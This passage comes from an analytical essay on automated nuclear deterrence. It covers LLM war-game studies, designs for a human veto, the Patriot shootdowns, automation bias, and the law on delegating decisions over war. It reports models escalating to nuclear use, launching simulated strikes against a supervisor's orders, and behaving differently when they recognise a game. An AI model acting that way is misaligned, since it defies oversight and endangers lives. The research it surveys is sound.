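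The theory of automated deterrence assumes that the defender will reliably punish an attack and that the challenger would rather back down than be punished. The models in this tournament did not fit either role well. A model's reputation as a defender did not always predict what it would do under pressure, and models acting as challengers tended to keep going after a threat. A state facing such a challenger might therefore make a fully believable threat and still be attacked.

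Payne argues that credibility on both sides can speed up a war. When Claude played itself, both sides had high credibility, and the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But GPT-5.2 also rated its own copy as highly credible, and that game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played only one game, so the difference may have more to do with the models than with credibility.

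Accidental escalations are stronger evidence of how a misunderstanding could grow. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side that escalated by accident knew it was unintended. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, though the models had been prompted to consider doing so, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

### Other experiments, before and since

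In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran a war game with five models, including GPT-4. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common and that violent ones were rare outliers. It adds that Xu and colleagues found similar risks in 12 newer models in 2025. Better reasoning did not remove the problem, and models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

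Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of Payne's tournament with newer models, but a much larger study has tested their advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording. It asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

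The models in that study gave a single recommendation and had no opponent to beat, which may be why their answers were so much calmer. However, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency supports the earlier concern that a government could not state exactly what would trigger such a model. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference isn't necessarily bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines.

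*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a one-move game where launching a nuclear strike always won and the other side could not retaliate. Each model played every version of the game 30 times. The table shows how often four of them launched.

| Model | Losing badly | Even | Winning easily | Winning easily, prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
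| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. When Touchent added a line instructing Claude Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English, the model's launch rate in the easy-win version rose from 40% to 93%. The rate was 37% when the instruction was to reason in Japanese instead. An engineer could make an edit like this for an unrelated reason and change a state's deterrent without realising it.

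### Did the game make the models escalate?

The scoring in Payne's tournament rewarded escalation. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count against the winner. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had crossed the tactical nuclear threshold, so a single limited strike made later threats count for more. The models did not see the scores, but they could see who gained territory after each turn.

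Models that escalated in these games may simply have been following their instructions, because some prompts also encouraged escalation. The prompt for the first-strike scenario stated that hesitating would mean "total annihilation" for each leader, and the one for the regime-survival scenario stated that "all options must be considered".

A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, also criticises the simulation's accidents, which could only make an action more severe. They happened 46 times and caused two of the three attacks on cities. The games with those two attacks ended before GPT-5.2 could explain that it had not meant to go so far. The post is right that these attacks should not count as GPT-5.2's choices. Payne acknowledges this, though he also writes once that GPT proved willing to reach the highest level.

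The best evidence that the rules matter comes from a small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and let the AI players choose their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. After the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used.

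They ran each version only a few times and accept that their results can't settle the question. Two other analysts, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, blame training data full of Cold War writing about coercion. Both explanations could be partly right. The rules alone can't explain the results of Payne's tournament, because the same alliance scenario produced a rapid nuclear escalation between Claude and Gemini and a 40-turn stalemate between two copies of GPT-5.2.

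A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is playing a game. In one decision, Claude referred to its "role as aggressor" and to "the instruction" that the opportunity might not return, which sounds more like reading a script than leading in a crisis. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine chose a move when he presented the decision as part of an academic game. Refusals were rare in the study by Jensen and colleagues, so the wording probably matters.

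The results are still not reassuring for a state that wants an automatic deterrent. If a model launches in games but refuses when it thinks the decision is real, the state's tests would exaggerate how likely the model is to retaliate. If the model mistakes a real crisis for a game and launches, it could start a nuclear war.

### How would people have played?

Payne compares his models with the record of real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. This comparison is poor because those leaders could die in a war they started, and they were not trying to win a game within 15 turns. Games also push people towards action, as League and Dawson observe, so human players might have escalated more than real governments do.

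Models have been compared more closely with people in crises without nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a conflict between the United States and China. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues gave six models the briefings and options that groups of MBA students had received in four simulations, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Depending on the model, its choices matched the students' 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.

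Both the students and the models chose more severe actions as the simulations went on. Gemini and Claude showed the largest increases, and the students' increase was in the middle of the range. Judging by the wording of their choices, Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned more towards sanctions and intervention in supply chains than the students did. A government that automated its sanctions might therefore get a different foreign policy depending on which company's model it bought. However, the comparison was with students rather than ministers, and the second round covered only 45 decisions.

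### Would any state use a chatbot this way?

No government is known to be planning to let a general chatbot decide on nuclear war, and Payne says nobody proposes it. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department staff found the suggestion odd and wondered why anyone would let AI make those decisions.

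A real system would probably have narrower instructions, different training and fewer options than the models in these experiments. The experiments also provide little evidence about fixed trigger rules, which do not take reputation into account or change as a deadline approaches. The results are more relevant to proposals in which a learned model would identify the type of attack or choose the response.

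The behavior seen in simulations also matters when AI models are used for advice. If officers asked a language model how to respond to an attack, its suggestions might include threatening to use nuclear weapons, and might change if they asked again.

### What a convincing test would need

League and Dawson propose starting with one version of one model and one scenario, and changing only whether the model picks its moves from a menu or writes its own, and whether it sets its own goal or receives one. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. Deadlines, scoring and accidents need to be tested in the same way, with some accidents that make an action milder and some crises in which conceding leaves a player better off than fighting.

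Testing delegation itself would require comparing a person, a published rule and a learned model as defenders. The same human and AI challengers would face all three and know which one they were facing. Researchers would have to count both deterred attacks and harmless incidents that led to retaliation, since automation can increase both. The human players should include officials and military officers, with the same briefings and time limits as the models.

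Such a test would need about 330 independent cases for each kind of defender to reliably tell a 25% rate of backing down from a 35% rate. Turns within one game influence each other, so that could mean hundreds of games for each kind. A state would also have to test the exact system it planned to use, including its instructions and data sources, and repeat the test after every update.

Researchers could check the results of simulated crises against real ones. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares how AI players behaved in a simulated dispute over Greenland with how governments behaved in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. But a model may simply repeat history it has learned. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. The highest levels of escalation also have no historical cases to compare with.

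## Can a state keep a human veto without losing the deterrent?

Testing cannot prove that an automated system will never launch by mistake, so a careful government would want someone to be able to stop it. But an adversary is supposed to believe the threat because no human can call it off. If both points hold, anything that makes the system easier to stop also gives the adversary more reason to doubt the threat.

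Nuclear forces have long faced a similar conflict, known as the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when someone with authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed the dilemma with Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 interview.

Suppose an officer carries out a genuine order 95% of the time and launches without one 1% of the time, though real rates would be far better. If two officers must act together and their errors are independent, unauthorised launches fall to 0.01%, but genuine orders succeed only 90% of the time. A state can do better than a single officer on both measures by building more two-officer posts. With three, at least one post carries out a genuine order 99.9% of the time, and the chance of an unauthorised launch is only 0.03%.

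Once a trigger rule replaces the president's decision, sensor readings that meet the rule's condition count as the order to retaliate. A weapon that "always" works when ordered will therefore also fire if those readings are a false alarm.

### Does a threat have to be unstoppable?

Take a machine that would answer a real attack with probability 0.9, and let *r* be the chance that a leader cancels the response. The attacker then faces punishment with probability

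*q* = 0.9 × (1 − *r*).

The attacker in the earlier example, who would gain 10 or lose 40, holds back as long as *q* is above 0.2. The leader could cancel up to 78% of genuine retaliations and still deter the attacker. If the punishment costs the attacker 1,000, the leader could cancel almost 99%. The leader has to use the veto sparingly only when the attacker badly wants the prize. If the prize is worth 60, the leader could cancel no more than a third.

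A leader might let a machine's strike continue even if he would never have ordered it himself, because people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, according to psychological research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). If a leader who would order retaliation only one time in ten let the machine proceed just as rarely, *q* would be 0.09 and the attack would go ahead. If he let it proceed three times in ten, *q* would be 0.27, which is enough to deter the attack. Nobody has tested whether this difference between ordering and allowing a strike holds for nuclear retaliation.

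The Estonia surveys offer some indirect support, because automation still made the threat more credible to the second group of citizens, whose version did not rule out an override. But those citizens may not have thought about that possibility.

A nuclear power defending its own territory has little need for automation. The conventional reason, given in an 80,000 Hours interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, is that contests between nuclear powers are decided by which side cares more and will run the greater risk.

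The conflict between safety and credibility is also only partial, because they depend on different uses of the veto. To be safe, a state needs someone who will stop the machine when there has been no attack. Its threat loses credibility only if that person would also stop the machine after a real attack. If a leader can't tell the two situations apart and cancels 90% of all launches, *q* is 0.09. If the leader cancels 90% of false launches but only half of genuine retaliations, *q* is 0.45.

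### Designing a veto

A state could limit the human decision to switching the system on, much as Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would. The leader would then make the last decision before there was any attack to judge. The state could also add an off switch that works only after 24 hours' notice. This would let the leader end the arrangement if he lost confidence in it, but not back down in the hour after an attack. He also couldn't use the switch to stop an immediate response to a false alarm.

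Delaying retaliation allows time to check whether an attack is real. A system that waited an hour after a radar warning could detect whether anything had exploded and, if nothing had, cancel the response without a human. The retaliating forces would have to survive the wait. If people can also cancel the response during that hour, the attacker can use the time to threaten them, for instance by promising to destroy the remaining cities unless they cancel.

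Spreading the veto among several people can help with both problems. For example, three people might judge independently, each with a 0.9 probability of cancelling a false launch and a 0.5 probability of cancelling a genuine retaliation.

| Who can stop the launch | False launches stopped | Chance that a real attack is punished |
|---|---|---|
| A single person | 90% | 45% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 11% |
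| Two of three together | 97.2% | 45% |
| All three together | 72.9% | 79% |

Requiring two of the three people to agree stops more false launches than relying on one person, and does not weaken the threat. If any one of them can stop the launch alone, the threat falls below the 0.2 needed to deter the attacker. As with Aambø's coalition, shared errors would eliminate these gains. Two or three people also take longer to decide than one, and this delay matters much more for a missile than for a tariff.

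An enemy will look for the people who hold the veto. If the system must wait for them to confirm that they do not object, the enemy can stop it from firing by killing them or jamming their radios. If the system treats silence as consent, a broken cable during a false alarm would leave them unable to stop it from firing.

A state could limit the harm a veto does to deterrence by making it work only while sensors report no nuclear explosion on home soil. Officers could then stop a response triggered by faulty radar, but once a city had been destroyed, a leader who lost his nerve couldn't use the veto and an enemy couldn't bully him into using it. This is probably the best available compromise for nuclear weapons, and the Soviet-built Perimeter system gets much of the same benefit by waiting for explosions. Such a veto doesn't help with a conventional attack, or with a single explosion that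 might be an accident or the work of terrorists.

A government could also announce that nobody can stop its system while secretly keeping a veto. Anyone who knew about the veto could reveal it. An adversary that believed the announcement would see no point in telephoning to clear up a false alarm, and might try to destroy the system first.

### The Patriot shootdown of 2003

All these designs assume that the person with the veto can use it well. The British Ministry of Defence's official account, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), describes a decision of this kind that an American crew in Kuwait had to make in the early hours of 23 March 2003.

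The second of two British Tornados was returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. Its crew, whom the Royal Air Force names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A US Army Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery.

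The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which is supposed to reply automatically with a code, but received no response. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They launched a missile, which killed both airmen instantly.

The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile from its flight path and other features, using broad criteria meant to cover such missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little time on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

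The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through another battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded one of the two relevant sets of IFF codes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, although ground crew had checked it before the flight. The fault was most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display.

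American investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A human had formally made the decision, but almost everything the crew knew came from the machine they were supposed to be checking. The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the computer's classification of the aircraft, but the computer had already used it to make that classification, so it was in effect counted twice.

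On 2 April, two Patriot missiles killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White in his F/A-18C. The Register (2004) quotes a journalist who saw a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" while operators stared at screens that had been showing false missile tracks.

Patriot batteries shot down eight Iraqi missiles in the war, and possibly a ninth. But according to MIT Technology Review, a Pentagon task force criticised their largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks. There were few real missiles and many friendly aircraft in the sky, so an alarm was more likely to be false than the procedures assumed.

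The crew believed that waiting might kill them. Officers deciding on retaliation wouldn't face that pressure if their weapons could survive an attack, so the case is a stronger warning about systems that must launch quickly than about ones that can wait.

### Would trained officers overrule the machine?

Kahn and colleagues measured how readily people abandon their own judgement when a machine disagrees. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn had run the same test on 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 of those adults, all 25 or younger and with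 some university education.

In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Among trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

Both groups also seemed to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues treat as evidence that people distrust algorithms more than they overtrust them. This figure is doubtful because the number of trials counted is almost exactly the number of easy trials with AI advice, so the count probably includes people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

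The cadets' results are encouraging, and training may be part of the reason. They switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. That is sensible if the testing is good, but good testing is hard to ensure for a nuclear warning system.

A real veto would be harder to use. Participants recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's and could keep it without effort, but an officer would have to act to stop a launch countdown. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people wrongly defer to automation more often when it is consistently accurate. Operators therefore become less likely to catch a warning system's rare mistakes as the system improves.

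A quality veto also depends on accurate information. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict a surprise American attack from signs such as blood bank stocks and the whereabouts of political leaders. Scharre says KGB officers had an incentive to submit reports, so they fed the system bogus data. He adds that if an AI system put the chance of an attack at 70%, nobody could verify the figure, and the system's explanation might not reflect how it had reached that number.

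More information won't necessarily help leaders. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their existing blind spots.

### Disobedience as a safeguard

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues in *Salvific User Error* (*Survival*, April–May 2026, summarised by the Russian news outlet RTVI) that deterrence owes much of its safety to human imperfection. Drawing on Schelling and the early nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie, he argues that deterrence needs time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, all of which people supply. Doubt, fear and caution lead officers such as Petrov to depart from their instructions when the instructions make no sense, even though these traits look like defects in a system designed for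 certainty.

Orlando accepts AI for intelligence and for making systems more reliable, but not for launch decisions. He concedes that no one can guarantee that rivals will obey a ban, but he sees an advantage in that uncertainty, because an attacker who merely suspects that retaliation might be automatic is less likely to attack. If he is right, a state can get some of the deterrent benefit without building an automatic retaliation system, simply because the technology exists. However, an adversary that believes the state has such a system will also fear its accidents.

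A defender of automation can answer that hesitation is only valuable when the alarm is false. If the missiles on Petrov's screen had been real, his doubts would have been the failure an attacker hopes for. Armed forces also can't easily plan for disobedience. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol. Two airmen died when the Patriot crew did what they had learned to do.

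People also panic. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

The Vincennes and Patriot cases suggest an arrangement that neither side usually considers, in which a machine can stop a launch but can't start one. The Vincennes would have held fire if its crew and computer had both needed to agree that the aircraft was hostile. The same rule would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had no independent view of the target. The rule would keep a faulty computer from starting a war on its own, but it would also make genuine retaliation slightly less certain.

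### Other ways to secure retaliation

An attacker may hope to destroy a state's weapons, kill the people who can order their use, or cut the link between the two. The state can guard against each of these dangers while keeping humans in charge.

Submarines at sea and mobile missiles are hard to destroy in a surprise attack. If enough of them would survive, the government does not need to launch before it understands what has happened. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident nuclear-armed states are that they can strike back after an attack, the less likely they seem to integrate AI in ways that speed up escalation. Automation could help a submarine avoid detection, but giving an automated system the power to launch would be reckless, because submarines, like uncrewed vessels, often lose radio contact for ordinary reasons.

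Leaders can pass authority to others in advance in case they are killed, as American presidents did for decades. Similarly, each of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carries a letter of last resort, which contains sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed. An adversary doesn't know what the letters say, so it cannot assume Britain won't retaliate.

Every additional person with launch authority is also another possible source of error. If each of five commanders had a 0.1% yearly chance of launching by mistake, the total would be about 0.5%, as high as the figure assumed earlier for a machine. A state can reduce this risk by requiring the two conditions of the American arrangement, signs of nuclear explosions at home and lost contact with the leadership. Automation could help by unlocking the commanders' codes when sensors showed that both conditions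 were met, but the commanders would still decide whether to use them. A fully automatic launch would add protection only if all the commanders were dead or unwilling to launch.

Better communications help a surviving leader's order reach the forces. Software can reroute messages around damaged links and detect when two command posts are receiving different data. AI may also give leaders more time by detecting attacks sooner, but that helps only if they can use the time. Scharre worries that rivals will instead compete to act faster, pushing people out of decisions they had meant to keep.

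Submarines, officers and radios can make retaliation possible, but they can't make anyone willing to carry it out. Automation can help with that problem. A state that doubts its officials would retaliate could start by automating threats that allow time for a check, such as sanctions that take effect after two weeks unless two of three named officials stop them. Automating nuclear retaliation would remove the officer who might refuse to launch, who is also the officer who might notice that the attack isn't real.

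## Who is responsible when the system decides, and what do current rules require?

After a mistaken launch, a court or an inquiry can ask the officer who approved it to explain the decision. If a machine made the decision, there may be nobody to ask. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine's decision causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. Most nuclear-armed governments have promised that humans will make launch decisions, but those promises don't establish who would be responsible for a strike that software had triggered or recommended.

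### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Slightly simplified, the argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its data and experience as well as its programming, so its makers and operators cannot always predict what it will do.
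3. When the machine does something they could neither predict nor prevent, they lacked the control and foresight that blame requires.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, so nobody is left to blame.

Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmers built the weapon to make choices they had not specified, and they may have warned the buyer about its limits. The commanding officer gave an order, but the more the weapon decides for itself, the less that order determines whom it kills. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

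The second step is true of learned models but hardly applies to fixed trigger rules, because anyone who approved such a rule could have asked what else might set it off.

### A strike after a false alarm

Suppose a president switches on a system that fires conventional missiles at a neighbouring country's airbase if a machine-learning model classifies that country's actions as an attack. The neighbour launches a research rocket, the model misclassifies it as an attack, and the missiles kill 300 people before anyone can intervene.

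By Sparrow's argument, nobody is to blame. The engineers had told the defence ministry that the model might misclassify unfamiliar launches. The general in charge of the missiles had followed a lawful order to keep them ready. The president did not know how the model would classify that rocket.

Critics of the argument reply that she can be responsible without knowing this, as long as she could foresee some false alarm setting off the system. If tests had put the chance of a mistaken strike at 1 in 200 each month and she left the system on for a year, she accepted a risk of about 6% that it would kill people in a country that had not attacked. A drunk driver is to blame for hitting a pedestrian he never saw, because he chose to drive. If the tests could not produce a figure, she took an unknown risk with other people's lives, and not knowing its size does little to excuse her.

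If officials hid the test results from her, most of the blame moves to them. People can deserve blame even when it is shared among many and hard to trace. American investigators cleared the Patriot crew of negligence in the Tornado shootdown, but the British inquiry found faults in the missile criteria and the training, both of which people had chosen.

The original argument still has some merit. Blaming the president for taking a risk is different from blaming her for 300 deaths, since another leader might take the same risk and kill nobody. If the risk was tiny and the testing careful, the deaths might be nobody's fault. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They think the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, which regulators can address by setting design standards. An automated deterrent does badly on that test,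 because the people living near the neighbour's airbase bear much of the risk and had no say in it.

The law can also require payment without proof of fault. Under a 1972 treaty, a state must pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after its nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris there in 1978. The United States paid $61.8 million for the Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Governments could agree on a similar no-fault rule for mistaken automated strikes.

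Taxpayers fund the compensation, though, so it may not worry a president much. A country could add a law that treats whoever switches on the system as having personally ordered every strike it carries out. That would close the legal gap and give leaders a reason to leave the system off. The law would be of little use after a nuclear war, when there might be no court to apply it.

The more immediate danger is that leaders will feel less responsible than they are. Erskine and Miller warn that people who mistake AI systems for agents able to bear responsibility may let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". *Why Humans, Not AI, Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024), from the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, raises the same worry about AI that gives a president ready-made options in a nuclear crisis. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Townhall,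 2026), a former officer in the Pentagon's command centre argues that a model's recommendation is no substitute for a chain of command, and that a named person should remain accountable for the most dangerous systems.

A person can approve a strike without anyone having checked the facts. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, during a war in which American forces used AI to sort targets. A person who approves a target without verifying the intelligence is legally answerable, but may have no better information than the software used.

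### Why starting a war differs from choosing a target

Most writing on military AI is about targeting. An officer choosing a target has to ask whether it is military and whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians. Somebody else has already decided to go to war, and that decision falls under the United Nations Charter, which prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

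The UN Charter requires a state that claims self-defence to report its action to the Security Council immediately, and a court may later require proof. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked its ships, and found the evidence insufficient. After the false alarm described above, the president could show that her system had reported an attack, but she could not prove that an attack had occurred.

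Erskine and Miller identify two ways AI could enter these decisions. It could advise leaders, or it could act by itself in what they call automated self-defence. A state might hand over part of the decision without meaning to. For example, a navy might buy uncrewed submarines to protect its ships, but those submarines and another country's could react to each other and escalate. Uncrewed aircraft could do the same, or software could retaliate automatically for a cyberattack.

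The companion article, *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026), examines two principles from the just war tradition, a body of moral thought about when and how to fight. One forbids a war with little prospect of success, and the other discourages limited strikes that are likely to escalate. Both involve probabilities, so they look like the parts of the decision best suited to AI.

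Renic concedes that people have a dismal record of predicting whether they can win a war. Governments regularly overestimate their chances, and many experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly in 2022. Software is not swayed by revenge or groupthink, so it might identify a hopeless war sooner. But it needs a definition of success. For Ukraine, that could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. If a model put the chances of these at 5%, 20% and 90% (invented figures), somebody would still have to decide which aim was worth a war.

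His example of Libya makes the point well. NATO's military victory over the Gaddafi government in 2011 was never in doubt, and a good forecasting system would surely have predicted it, but the country then collapsed politically. In Vietnam, American leaders relied on enemy body counts and underestimated how long their opponents would keep fighting. They did this without AI, so the example shows that a government can very carefully measure the wrong thing, not that people reason better than machines.

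Renic mainly discusses AI advice, but his argument also counts against automatic retaliation. Once deterrence has failed, carrying out the threat may achieve nothing, as with the defender in the earlier example for whom fighting was worth −3. A leader who considered the prospect of success at that point might be morally obliged to hold back, but the machine is designed to prevent her from considering it. A supporter of automation can answer that she made the moral choice when she switched the machine on, and that the threat would probably never need to be carried out. That answer is stronger for a fixed rule than for a learned model that would choose the response later.

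Decisions about war and spending usually belong to named institutions. According to AI Frontiers, under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. Other governments therefore know whom to contact, but the chairman does not have to explain himself to voters, so naming an office does not make its holder accountable. In a democracy, a finance minister has to defend a budget before legislators who can amend it, and auditors later check where the money went.

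A language model could write a justification for a budget or a war. Erskine and Miller argue that this justification would be only a string of probable words, because such models do not deliberate or seek the truth. Even someone who thinks this underestimates current models should be careful about treating the text as a reason. A minister's stated reasons can also be false, but opponents can question her, compare her answers with what she said last year, and vote her out.

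### Can a parliament give away its power over war and spending?

No court appears to have ruled on whether a legislature may let an AI system declare war or set a budget. Older cases about automatic rules suggest that a narrow trigger would be easier to defend than a general grant of authority.

In the *Brig Aurora* case of 1813, the United States Supreme Court allowed a trigger of this kind, in which a law depends on a future event. Congress had provided that trade restrictions would resume against Britain or France if the other country stopped violating American trading rights and the president proclaimed it. Congress wrote the rule, and the president only had to determine whether the violations had stopped. Since 1928 the Court has also required Congress to give an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power. A law imposing specified tariffs if foreign troops land on a particular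 island would probably pass this test, but one authorizing whatever spending keeps the country safe probably would not.

Whoever decides that the event has happened still exercises power. The 1985 law that introduced sequesters had the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, calculate the automatic cuts that the president then had to order. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that this work required judgement about facts and about what the law meant, rejecting supporters' description of it as essentially mechanical. The Court struck the arrangement down because Congress could remove the Comptroller General, so he could not carry out executive functions. If calculating a budget cut exercises executive power, deciding that an invasion has begun surely does too. An American law that gave this job to software would therefore probably need an official to adopt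 the software's finding and answer for it.

Congress has more freedom in how it provides money. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which did not depend on an annual vote, because the law identified the source of the money and its purpose. A mobilisation fund that paid out after an attack might meet the same test.

Germany's constitution already allows a "state of defence" to take effect automatically. Parliament normally declares it by a two-thirds vote. If an armed attack is under way and the authorities cannot act at once, the declaration counts as made from the moment the attack began. This solves the problem of leaders being unable to respond, but it changes only the country's legal status and does not launch any weapons. The federal president announces the time of the attack as soon as circumstances allow, so a person still confirms that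 it happened.

Germany's Constitutional Court has set tighter limits on delegating control of the budget. In a 2011 ruling on financial aid to other eurozone countries, it held that parliament may not transfer its responsibility for the budget to others through open-ended authorisations, or submit to mechanisms that could create incalculable burdens without its consent. Giving a learned model control of the treasury's accounts would raise both objections. A fund with a fixed ceiling and a defined trigger might avoid them.

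In Britain, by contrast, the government can go to war under an inherited royal power and does not legally need a parliamentary vote. But spending requires Parliament's authority, and no Parliament can bind the next. A lawful automatic rule in any of the three countries would therefore probably be limited in scope and open to repeal, and both give an adversary reason to doubt it.

### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

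The best-known international commitment is one sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), which records that the two leaders agreed on "the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), this was the first such statement by the United States and China. The newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included a similar statement.

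The sentence is not a treaty, and it does not define control or provide a way to check compliance. The leaders mentioned only the decision, not how it is carried out, so the sentence is narrower than some descriptions of it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, cites the agreement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Lowther and McGiffin could claim that their automatic mode complies, since a president would have chosen the responses in advance.

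In Section 1638 of its defence policy act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions". The text appears in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Positive actions require somebody to do something, so a system that treats an officer's silence as approval would seem to break the principle.

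It is less clear how firmly Section 1638 binds a president. AGORA, a database of AI laws, records its title as a "Sense of Congress", a label that legislators normally use for opinions without legal force (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The House had proposed a policy of keeping a "human in the loop" for critical nuclear decisions, but the Senate's version had no equivalent, according to a comparison by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, claims that it "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making, which is too strong for a clause built around the word "should" (Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*). Encode also notes that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

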